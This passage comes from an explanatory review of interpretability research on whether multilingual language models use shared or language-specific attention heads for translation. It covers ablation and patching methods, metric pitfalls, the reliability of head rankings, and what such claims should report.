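Lasnier and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, so they have no overlap percentage to compare with the other results. The token alignment heads that Liu, Han and colleagues found were also largely the same across language pairs.

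### Why the length of the list matters

An overlap figure depends on how many heads are on each list (k) and how many the model has. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and two directions share the same top 8, but the order of the other 1,016 is random in each direction. For lists of at least 8 heads, the expected number in common is:

8 + (k − 8)² / 1,016

| Heads on each list | Expected number in common | Share of each list |
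|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 40 | 9 | 23% |
| 512 | 258 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, but as the lists get longer, the overlap falls from 100 percent to 23 percent and then rises again. Short lists contain only the heads that stand out, medium lists add heads in a more or less arbitrary order, and very long lists overlap because they contain most of the model's heads.

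Two lists of heads overlap more by chance when the model has fewer heads. Two random lists of 20 share 0.4 heads on average in a model with 1,024 heads, but about 4 in a model with 96. In Llama-2-7B, two random lists of about 50 heads would share only 2 or 3, so an overlap of 60 percent is far more than chance would produce.

### Training heads chosen for a different language

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether heads chosen for one direction are useful in others. They trained only the heads that were crucial for translating from English to Chinese, then tested Llama-2-7B on Czech and Japanese. The table gives BLEU scores:

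| Direction | Before training | Whole model | English-to-Chinese heads | Random parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 4.4 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 |
| English to Japanese | 6.1 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| Czech to English | 23.7 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 29.1 |
| Japanese to English | 10.8 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 14.0 |

Training the chosen heads worked slightly better than training the whole model in all four directions. Training random parts again produced a good deal of the gain, between 41 and 70 percent. The experiment shows that heads chosen for Chinese are good to train for Czech, but showing that they are the best would require a comparison with heads chosen for Czech itself.

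### The same question in an older system

Before large language models were commonly used for translation, researchers asked whether different language pairs share attention heads. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, studied an encoder-decoder system that translated French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. It had 96 self-attention heads in the encoder and 48 cross-attention heads.

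They first scored heads by their attention patterns. One measure, confidence, is a head's highest attention weight at each position, averaged across positions. Another, coverage, reflects how much attention each source token receives. With each measure, they found much the same heads for all five languages.

The researchers also ranked heads by removing them one at a time. At each step, they tested the removal of every remaining head and permanently removed the one whose loss lowered BLEU least. For the encoder alone, this means translating the development sentences 96 + 95 + … + 1 = 4,656 times for each language. The procedure accounts for backup heads, because removing a head lowers BLEU more once its substitutes are gone.

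Kim and colleagues could remove around 30 percent of the heads with little loss of quality and no retraining, and the most important heads were again similar across languages. But removing one cross-attention head, (2, 7), lowered BLEU by up to 0.5 points for the four European languages and raised it by 0.03 for Korean. One encoder head mattered a lot for Korean but little for Spanish.

These differences are small. Because the system always translated into English, the experiment could find heads specific to a source language but not ones specific to a target language. Still, it shows that a mostly shared set of heads can include a few exceptions, which averaging over languages would hide.

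### Scoring heads for one language at a time

*Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for language-specific heads directly. Its method, LAHIS (Language Attention Head Importance Scores), estimates how much worse a model would predict text in a given language without each head. The text comes from Wikipedia articles, so the scores measure a head's importance for processing a language, whether or not the head helps with translation.

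Removing the heads one by one would take 1,024 separate tests in Aya-23-8B. LAHIS instead multiplies each head's output by a number called a gate, m. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. In the forward pass, the model reads the text and the researchers calculate the loss, L, which is higher when the model gives the actual next tokens a lower probability. The backward pass then gives the gradient of the loss for every gate at once. The score for a head is:

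score = average over texts of |m × ∂L/∂m|, counting only texts where ∂L/∂m is negative

A negative gradient means a stronger output from the head would reduce the loss, so the head is helping. Texts with positive gradients count as zeros in the average. For example, if the gate is 1 and the gradients on three texts are −0.6, −0.3 and +0.6, the score is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.3.

By the same estimate, removing this head would raise the loss by 0.6 and 0.3 on the first two texts and lower it by 0.6 on the third, an average increase of only 0.1. LAHIS therefore overrates heads that help on some texts and hurt on others. Like attribution patching, LAHIS is only an estimate, so its ranking also needs to be checked by removing the heads and measuring the effect.

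### Language-general and language-specific heads

The researchers applied LAHIS to Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using 7 to 10 languages for each model. A few heads had high scores in every language. The researchers found these by listing the top 4 percent of heads for each language in Aya and the top 19 percent in Llama, then keeping the heads on every list. That left about 1 percent of all heads in Aya and 5 percent in Llama, roughly a quarter of each list. The two models are hard to compare because Llama's lists were much longer.

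Removing these language-general heads lowered the average quality of summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, as measured by BERTScore, which compares a summary with a reference by meaning. Removing random heads changed the averages by less than 1 point. The models sometimes wrote repetitive or meaningless text without the language-general heads, so they may need these heads for almost anything.

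For the language-specific heads, Liu, Song and colleagues took the top 2 percent for each language and excluded the language-general ones. They then removed each language's heads and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The table gives English and one of the most affected languages in each model:

| Model and language | All heads | Random heads removed | That language's heads removed |
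|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Llama, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

In almost every case, removing a language's heads hurt that language more than the others. This is the best evidence for specialisation, because general damage would have affected all the languages. English had the smallest percentage increase in all three models. The models may spread their processing of English over more heads, so losing 2 percent of them matters less.

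The researchers use "language-specific" loosely, excluding only heads that were on every language's list. A head on nine of Aya's ten lists would count as specific to each of those nine languages. Spanish and Portuguese could easily share such heads without either language having any of its own.

### Removing English heads to correct the language

When Liu, Song and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to summarise articles in other languages, it often wrote in English, even though the instructions were in the same language as the article. They removed some of the top English heads and tested 100 summaries per language:

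| Language | Correct language, before | Correct language, after | BERTScore, before | BERTScore, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

Much of the improvement in BERTScore probably comes from writing in the right language, since the score hardly changed for Japanese, where the output was already almost always in the right language. The result fits the idea that the model defaults to English and that removing English heads weakens this default. But the researchers did not include the comparison with random heads that they made elsewhere, and they reported removing 5 percent of heads for Spanish and Vietnamese but 1 percent for the other languages. They also used only one model and did not test translation.

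The heads also affect which language a model takes its answer from. In another test, a prompt gave a person's job as "scientist" in one language and "teacher" in another, then asked about the job in English. The models tended to give the job stated closer to the question. Strengthening the heads for the language of the earlier statement, or removing those for the language of the later one, made the models give the earlier answer about 10 percentage points more often. A multilingual model could therefore use the same heads both to understand a language and to favor text written in it.

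### English and Hindi heads in Aya

In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) searched for language-specific heads in Aya-23-8B, which Cohere developed for 23 languages. He tested only English and Hindi, using a version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. He removed each of the 384 heads in the last 12 layers, one at a time, and asked the same 500 questions in both languages. Another language model judged the answers.

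Naufil sorted the heads into those that affected only English, only Hindi, both languages or neither. He lists 31 heads as specific to English. He lists only 12 as affecting neither language, so even very small changes must have counted as effects. One question is 0.2 percent of the test, so a head that changed one English answer and no Hindi answers could appear to be specific to English.

Two of the examples suggest this is a real problem. In one, removing any one of eight heads changed "insoluble uranium compounds" to "soluble uranium compounds". In the other, removing any one of five heads corrected a wrong answer about a treaty. The model was probably close to undecided on these questions, so a small disturbance could change its answer, whatever the removed head normally did. Repeating the test with new questions would show whether the same heads still appeared specific to English.

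The search also missed most of the layers where others had found important heads. In Aya, Brinton and colleagues found the strongest translation heads in layers 15 to 20, and the high-scoring heads in the LAHIS experiments are mostly in the lower layers.

### How both kinds of head can exist in one model

Shared heads and language-specific heads can work at different stages of the same task. To translate from Thai to Korean, a model has to combine Thai tokens into words, carry the meaning forward and write Korean. The first and last steps depend on the language, but the middle one doesn't have to. This would fit the finding that LAHIS's heads are concentrated in the lower layers and the shared translation heads in the middle ones. The account is only plausible so far, because nobody has run both searches on the same model and then removed each group of heads during translation.

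Two translation directions can also share a head that writes different output for each language, so an overlap figure doesn't show that they use the head in the same way. The top language head that Lasnier and colleagues found in Gemma-3-12B wrote different vectors for most target languages. Suppose a head writes (4, 0) for French and (0, 4) for Korean. It would be on both languages' lists, and removing it would harm translation into both, but its French output would be useless for writing Korean.

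### Rare languages and pairs without English

Most of the evidence comes from languages with plenty of written text. Wolof is the clearest exception. Lasnier and colleagues measured a difference in the heads' output for Wolof, but this doesn't show that the model uses different heads for it.

*Soteria* (2025) reports that the strongest heads for low-resource languages, which have little training text, lie in later layers. One possible reason is that models struggle more to write these languages than to read them, which would make heads near the output more important. But head rankings are least reliable for languages a model barely knows, such as Swahili for Qwen.

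An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by training a model on more text in a language such as Wolof and repeating the search at intervals. If the important heads became the same as those for French, the original difference would have come from the model's poor knowledge of Wolof. If they stayed different after the model had learned to translate Wolof well, Wolof would have heads of its own.

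The evidence for pairs without English is somewhat better. Of the 56 directions that Brinton and colleagues tested, 42 don't include English, and some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested combine Chinese with German, Russian or French. Brinton and colleagues also excluded English and again predicted BLEU from single-language scores. Adding a term for the combination of source and target still explained at most another 0.4 percent of the variation. This suggests that including English didn't obscure large differences between pairs, though the analysis didn't examine individual heads.

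None of these experiments tested heads on a pair of rare languages, such as Wolof and Xhosa. The model would have to translate between two languages it handles poorly, and English text might help little with either.

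## Why do different methods find different heads?

Lasnier and colleagues checked whether the important heads from three earlier studies also stood out in their own search. They compared two of the studies in Llama-2-7B and the third in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Heads | Earlier ranking | Result in the new search |
|---|---|---|
| (31, 8) | first for Zhang and colleagues | almost no effect |
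| (30, 18), (14, 10), (12, 17), (16, 26) | the rest of their top five | language heads |
| (15, 9) | eighth on the same list | third-ranked equivalence head |
| (9, 25), (12, 15), (12, 28) | three of the top five for Wang and colleagues | among the top five equivalence heads |
| Qwen's token alignment heads | selected by Liu and colleagues | on neither list |

The matches in Llama-2-7B are very unlikely to be due to chance. Two lists of five heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 would share at least three heads less than once in a million tries. Even if both lists were drawn from the same eight layers, this would happen only about once in 28,000 tries.

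The comparison is incomplete because Lasnier and colleagues don't report where the other nine of the 12 heads from Wang and colleagues ranked, or where the sixth and seventh heads from Zhang and colleagues did. They also checked the alignment heads in a different model from the other heads, so it is unknown whether the alignment heads overlap with the other lists in Llama-2-7B.

### What each method can find

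The studies changed different parts of the prompt and measured the effects in different places:

| Study | What changes | What stays the same | Where the researchers intervene | What a head must do to score high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | the language name or the request | the source word | the head's direct path to the output, at the last token | write something different when the prompt asks for a translation |
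| Wang and colleagues | which translation goes with which example | both languages | the head's output, replaced with an average | signal that the examples match |
| Lasnier and colleagues, language heads | the language of the example translations | their meaning | the head's output, replaced with an average, at one chosen token | write a similar signal for the target language whatever the sentence |
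| Lasnier and colleagues, equivalence heads | whether the examples match | the target language | the same | write a similar signal for matching meaning whatever the sentence |
| Liu and colleagues | nothing | everything | nowhere (they record attention) | attend most to the matching source token |
| Brinton and colleagues | the sentence to translate | the languages, examples and reference translation | the head's output at the last token of the prompt | write something about this sentence before the translation begins |

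These differences could explain most of the pattern. Replacing 中文 with "Nothing" removes the target language but leaves the source word in place, so it should reveal language heads. Four of the top five heads that Zhang and colleagues identified were language heads.

Wang and colleagues labelled every sentence with its language in both the clean and corrupted prompts and changed only the pairing of the examples, as in the search for equivalence heads. One of these two studies measured the effect over the whole target sentence and the other at a single token, but three of the top five heads were the same in both. The choice of prompts may therefore matter more than the choice of token, at least for the strongest heads.

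Token alignment heads should be almost impossible to find by patching in an average, because the average contains little information about any particular word. Lasnier and colleagues likewise attribute the missing heads to the different aims of the two searches.

Swapping the source sentence can reveal heads that carry its content, but Brinton and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, and an alignment head would act mostly after that token. Nobody seems to have compared the heads they found with the other lists, and they used none of the models that Lasnier and colleagues studied.

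This explanation is an inference from the experiments' designs. The studies also differ in their prompts, models and measures, any of which could have changed the rankings.

### Why does head (31, 8) drop out?

Lasnier and colleagues probably did not confuse the layer and head numbers. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so (31, 8) could also mean head 31 of layer 8, and one caption by Zhang and colleagues does put the head number first. But Zhang and colleagues write that the crucial heads are in the middle and final layers, which rules out layer 8. The other matches also suggest that Lasnier and colleagues read the numbers in the right order.

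The methods may find different heads because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct word, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can pick out components that raise many logits at once. Head (31, 8) is in the last layer, with only one MLP after it. If it raises the logits of nearly all tokens equally, it could score high on Zhang and colleagues' measure but have little or no effect on the probabilities that Lasnier and colleagues measured.

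Alternatively, the head may pass on the source word but attend to it only when the prompt asks for a translation. Replacing the head's output with its output from the other prompt would then remove the word and lower the logit of 云. Lasnier and colleagues would have missed this because they patched in an average.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by patching head (31, 8) and recording the logits of 云 and a few hundred other tokens. If all the logits fell together, the high score would be an artefact of the measure. If mainly the logit of 云 fell, the experimenter could then change "cloud" to "snow" and check whether the head's output raised the logit of the Chinese word for snow instead.

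### Testing the explanation

The best test would use one model and one set of sentences, and change the parts of the method separately. In Llama-2-7B, an experimenter could compare:

- three changes to the prompt: the target language, the matching of the examples, or the sentence to translate
- two replacements: the head's output on the matching clean prompt, or its average over many clean prompts
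- two places to patch: the last token of the prompt, or every position from which the model predicts a token of the translation

That makes 12 rankings. With 1,024 heads and 166 sets of prompts, it would take about 2 million runs for one translation direction.

If this explanation is right, language heads should rank highest when the target language changes, whichever replacement is used. Alignment heads should rank high only when the source sentence changes and the experimenter patches the head's own output throughout the translation. If they rank low even under those conditions, they may not carry the source words, or other heads may supply the same words. The explanation is wrong if the rankings depend more on where the experimenter patches than on what changes in the prompt.

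### Removing a head can mean several things

Suppose a head writes three numbers. The first is 6 on any text, the second is 4 when the prompt asks for French, and the third depends on the source word. For "dog" its output is (6, 4, 5). An experimenter could replace this with:

| Replacement | New output | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| zero | (0, 0, 0) | everything, including the usual 6 |
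| average over requests for French | (6, 4, 0) | the word |
| average over prompts that ask for no translation | (6, 0, 0) | the word and the signal for French |
| output from a request to translate "house" | (6, 4, −3) | "dog", replaced with "house" |

Lasnier and colleagues replaced each head's output with zeros, Brinton and colleagues replaced it with its average over translation prompts, and Zhang and colleagues replaced it with its average over prompts that no longer asked for a translation. These replacements remove different information, so the studies could get different results even for the same head. Testing each head with both kinds of average would help, because if the average from prompts without a translation request did more damage, the extra damage would come from losing the signal for French.

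A head may never produce its average output, just as it may never produce zero. For example, if the third number in its output is 5 for half of all words and −5 for the rest, that number's average is 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend replacing an output with one from another real prompt, which tends to keep the model closer to its normal state and lets the experimenter choose what changes. When replacing several heads' outputs at once, it makes sense to take the replacements from the same prompt, since mixing prompts could combine outputs that never occur together in the model.

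### When other heads compensate

Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads made up for about 70 percent of the loss. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of "chien", and head B adds 1.4 only when A is missing. Removing A lowers the logit by 0.6, removing B has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 2. Testing one head at a time would therefore underestimate A's effect and miss B's.

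When researchers remove heads and let the rest of the model adjust, it can compensate for the missing heads. This can't happen in path patching as Zhang and colleagues used it, because they held the other heads fixed.

One remedy is to remove heads in groups, or one after another as Kim and colleagues did in their older translation system. Another is to remove the head twice, once with later heads held fixed and once with them free to respond. A much smaller loss when they are free to respond would suggest that they compensate. But holding them fixed also blocks the removed head's normal influence through them, so the comparison could understate the compensation.

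Heads that work against the correct answer can also make an incomplete search look complete. Suppose the helpful heads together add 6 to the correct word's logit and the harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 4. An experimenter who found helpful heads that add only 4, and none of the harmful ones, would seem to have explained the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence can reveal the missing heads because it measures any departure from the model's normal probabilities, but it also picks up changes unrelated to translation.

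### Checking gradient estimates

In the earlier two-token example of attribution patching, the head's real effect was 2.11, but the estimate was 0.11 or 5.28, depending on which end of the change the gradient was taken at.

Averaging gradients from several points along the way is more accurate. The correct token's advantage in that example rises from −2 to 4. If we divide the rise into three equal steps and take the gradient in the middle of each, we get 0.731, 0.269 and 0.047. Multiplying their average, 0.349, by the total change of 6 gives 2.09, which is very close to the real effect. Wang and colleagues used a similar calculation with 20 steps to rank individual units in the MLPs, but not to rank heads.

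For heads, this would take little compute only if the experimenter changed all of them together, and the result would then describe a joint change instead of a change to one head. A simpler check is to run exact patching on the top 50 heads and on 50 chosen at random. The random heads are important because a poor estimate could give a useful head a score near zero, and testing only the top 50 would miss this error.

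### Choosing what to measure

The metric Heimersheim and Nanda trust most is the difference between two logits, such as the logit of the correct French word minus that of a Spanish word. This difference doesn't change when something raises both logits equally, but it can increase when a patch merely damages the model.

Suppose the French word has a logit of 2 in the corrupted run, the Spanish word has 5, and 1,000 other tokens have −3 each. If a patch halves all the logits, the gap between French and Spanish shrinks from 3 to 1.5, which is an improvement when measured by logit difference. But the French word's probability falls from 3.6 to 1.1 percent, because the 1,000 other tokens become more likely.

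Log-probability would reveal this damage, but it barely changes once the right answer is nearly certain. Changes in raw probability depend heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 50 to 88 percent, or only from 0.2 to 1.5 percent. Accuracy can miss even large effects if they don't change the model's top choice.

Raw probability is even harder to use with whole sentences. Wang and colleagues describe averaging the change in the probability of the whole target sentence. Suppose a head makes every token 5 percent more likely, in relative terms. The probability of a 10-token sentence with a probability of 0.8 per token would rise by 0.068, while that of a 30-token sentence with 0.6 per token would rise by only 0.0000007. The short sentence would almost completely determine the average. On a logarithmic scale, the changes are 0.49 and 1.46,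 so the long sentence counts for more. Dividing each logarithmic change by the number of tokens would give both sentences the same score.

Calculating several measures from the same run takes almost no extra compute. If a head ranks high on only one measure, as (31, 8) might, the researchers need to find out why.

### Would a second search find the same heads?

A list of heads can also depend on random choices in the search. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tested this in models that process images. The researchers chose heads using dictionaries, which are sets of features learned from the model's internal vectors, and then retrained them from different random starting points. In one version of CLIP, which matches images with text, the new rankings of heads had correlations of at least 0.989 with the original. In the vision parts of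 a Gemma and a Qwen model, at most one head changed in any test.

The result was different for InternVL, another model that handles images and text. The overlap between the heads selected in two runs (Jaccard index) fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest, and intervening on the selected heads had no effect. The researchers suggest that the model had no localised mechanism. One model can't establish a general rule, but when repeated runs select different heads, there is good reason to doubt the selection.

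Results can also depend on which random heads are drawn for comparison. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed random heads from the same layers as the heads being studied, then repeated this with eight more random sets. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about 1 percentage point of each other. In Pythia 1B, the random heads had a large effect that depended mainly on which ones were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when random heads have a large or unexpected effect. This would be sensible for the experiment by Brinton and colleagues, where random heads did about half as much damage as the chosen ones. Lasnier and colleagues drew new random heads for every generation, so their control already averages over many draws.

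Results can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues chose heads using one prompt format, then added the heads' vectors to five others when translating from English into Chinese:

| Prompt, in outline | Wrong language, before | Wrong language, after |
|---|---|---|
| "Given the following source text … a good Chinese translation is:" | 28.6% | 5.8% |
| "If the original version says … then the Chinese version should say:" | 56.0% | 15.6% |
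| "What is the Chinese translation of the sentence …?" | 99.0% | 90.6% |
| "English: … = Chinese:" | 39.0% | 18.1% |
| "… translates into Chinese as:" | 69.6% | 27.4% |

The vectors helped every time, but only slightly when the prompt was a question. A researcher who had tried only that prompt might have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. The test shows that the vectors work with other prompts, but searching with those prompts might still have picked different heads.

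Retraining the model could also change the list. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token in small models trained from different random starting points. These heads developed very similarly across copies of a model, but their positions varied considerably. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) addresses whether two teams using the same design and data would get the same heads, and warns against treating a mechanism found in one trained model as definitive.

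A retrained Llama-2-7B might have an equivalence head somewhere other than (15, 9), so researchers trying to replicate the finding in other models should look for a head that does the same job, wherever it is. The main studies of translation heads used publicly released models, each from a single training run, so they can't show how much the heads would vary between runs.

### What should a claim report?

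A claim to have found a translation head should include at least:

1. The exact model, its number of layers and heads, and whether the layer or the head comes first in the numbering.
2. The full prompts, with a list of everything that differs between the clean and corrupted versions.
3. Which output the researchers replaced, what they replaced it with, at which token, and whether later heads could respond.
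4. Scores for every head on at least two measures, so that other researchers can compare complete rankings. If the scores are gradient estimates, the report should include exact results for some high-ranked heads and some random ones.
5. The overlap between rankings from separate sets of sentences and from at least two prompt formats.
6. The effect of removing the heads on new sentences, both one at a time and as a group, with examples of the resulting translations.
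7. The effect of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, with at least five draws and the spread of the results.
8. The damage to a task that doesn't involve translation, compared with the damage from random heads.
9. The specific job that the tests support, such as "helps the model write French when the examples are in other languages".
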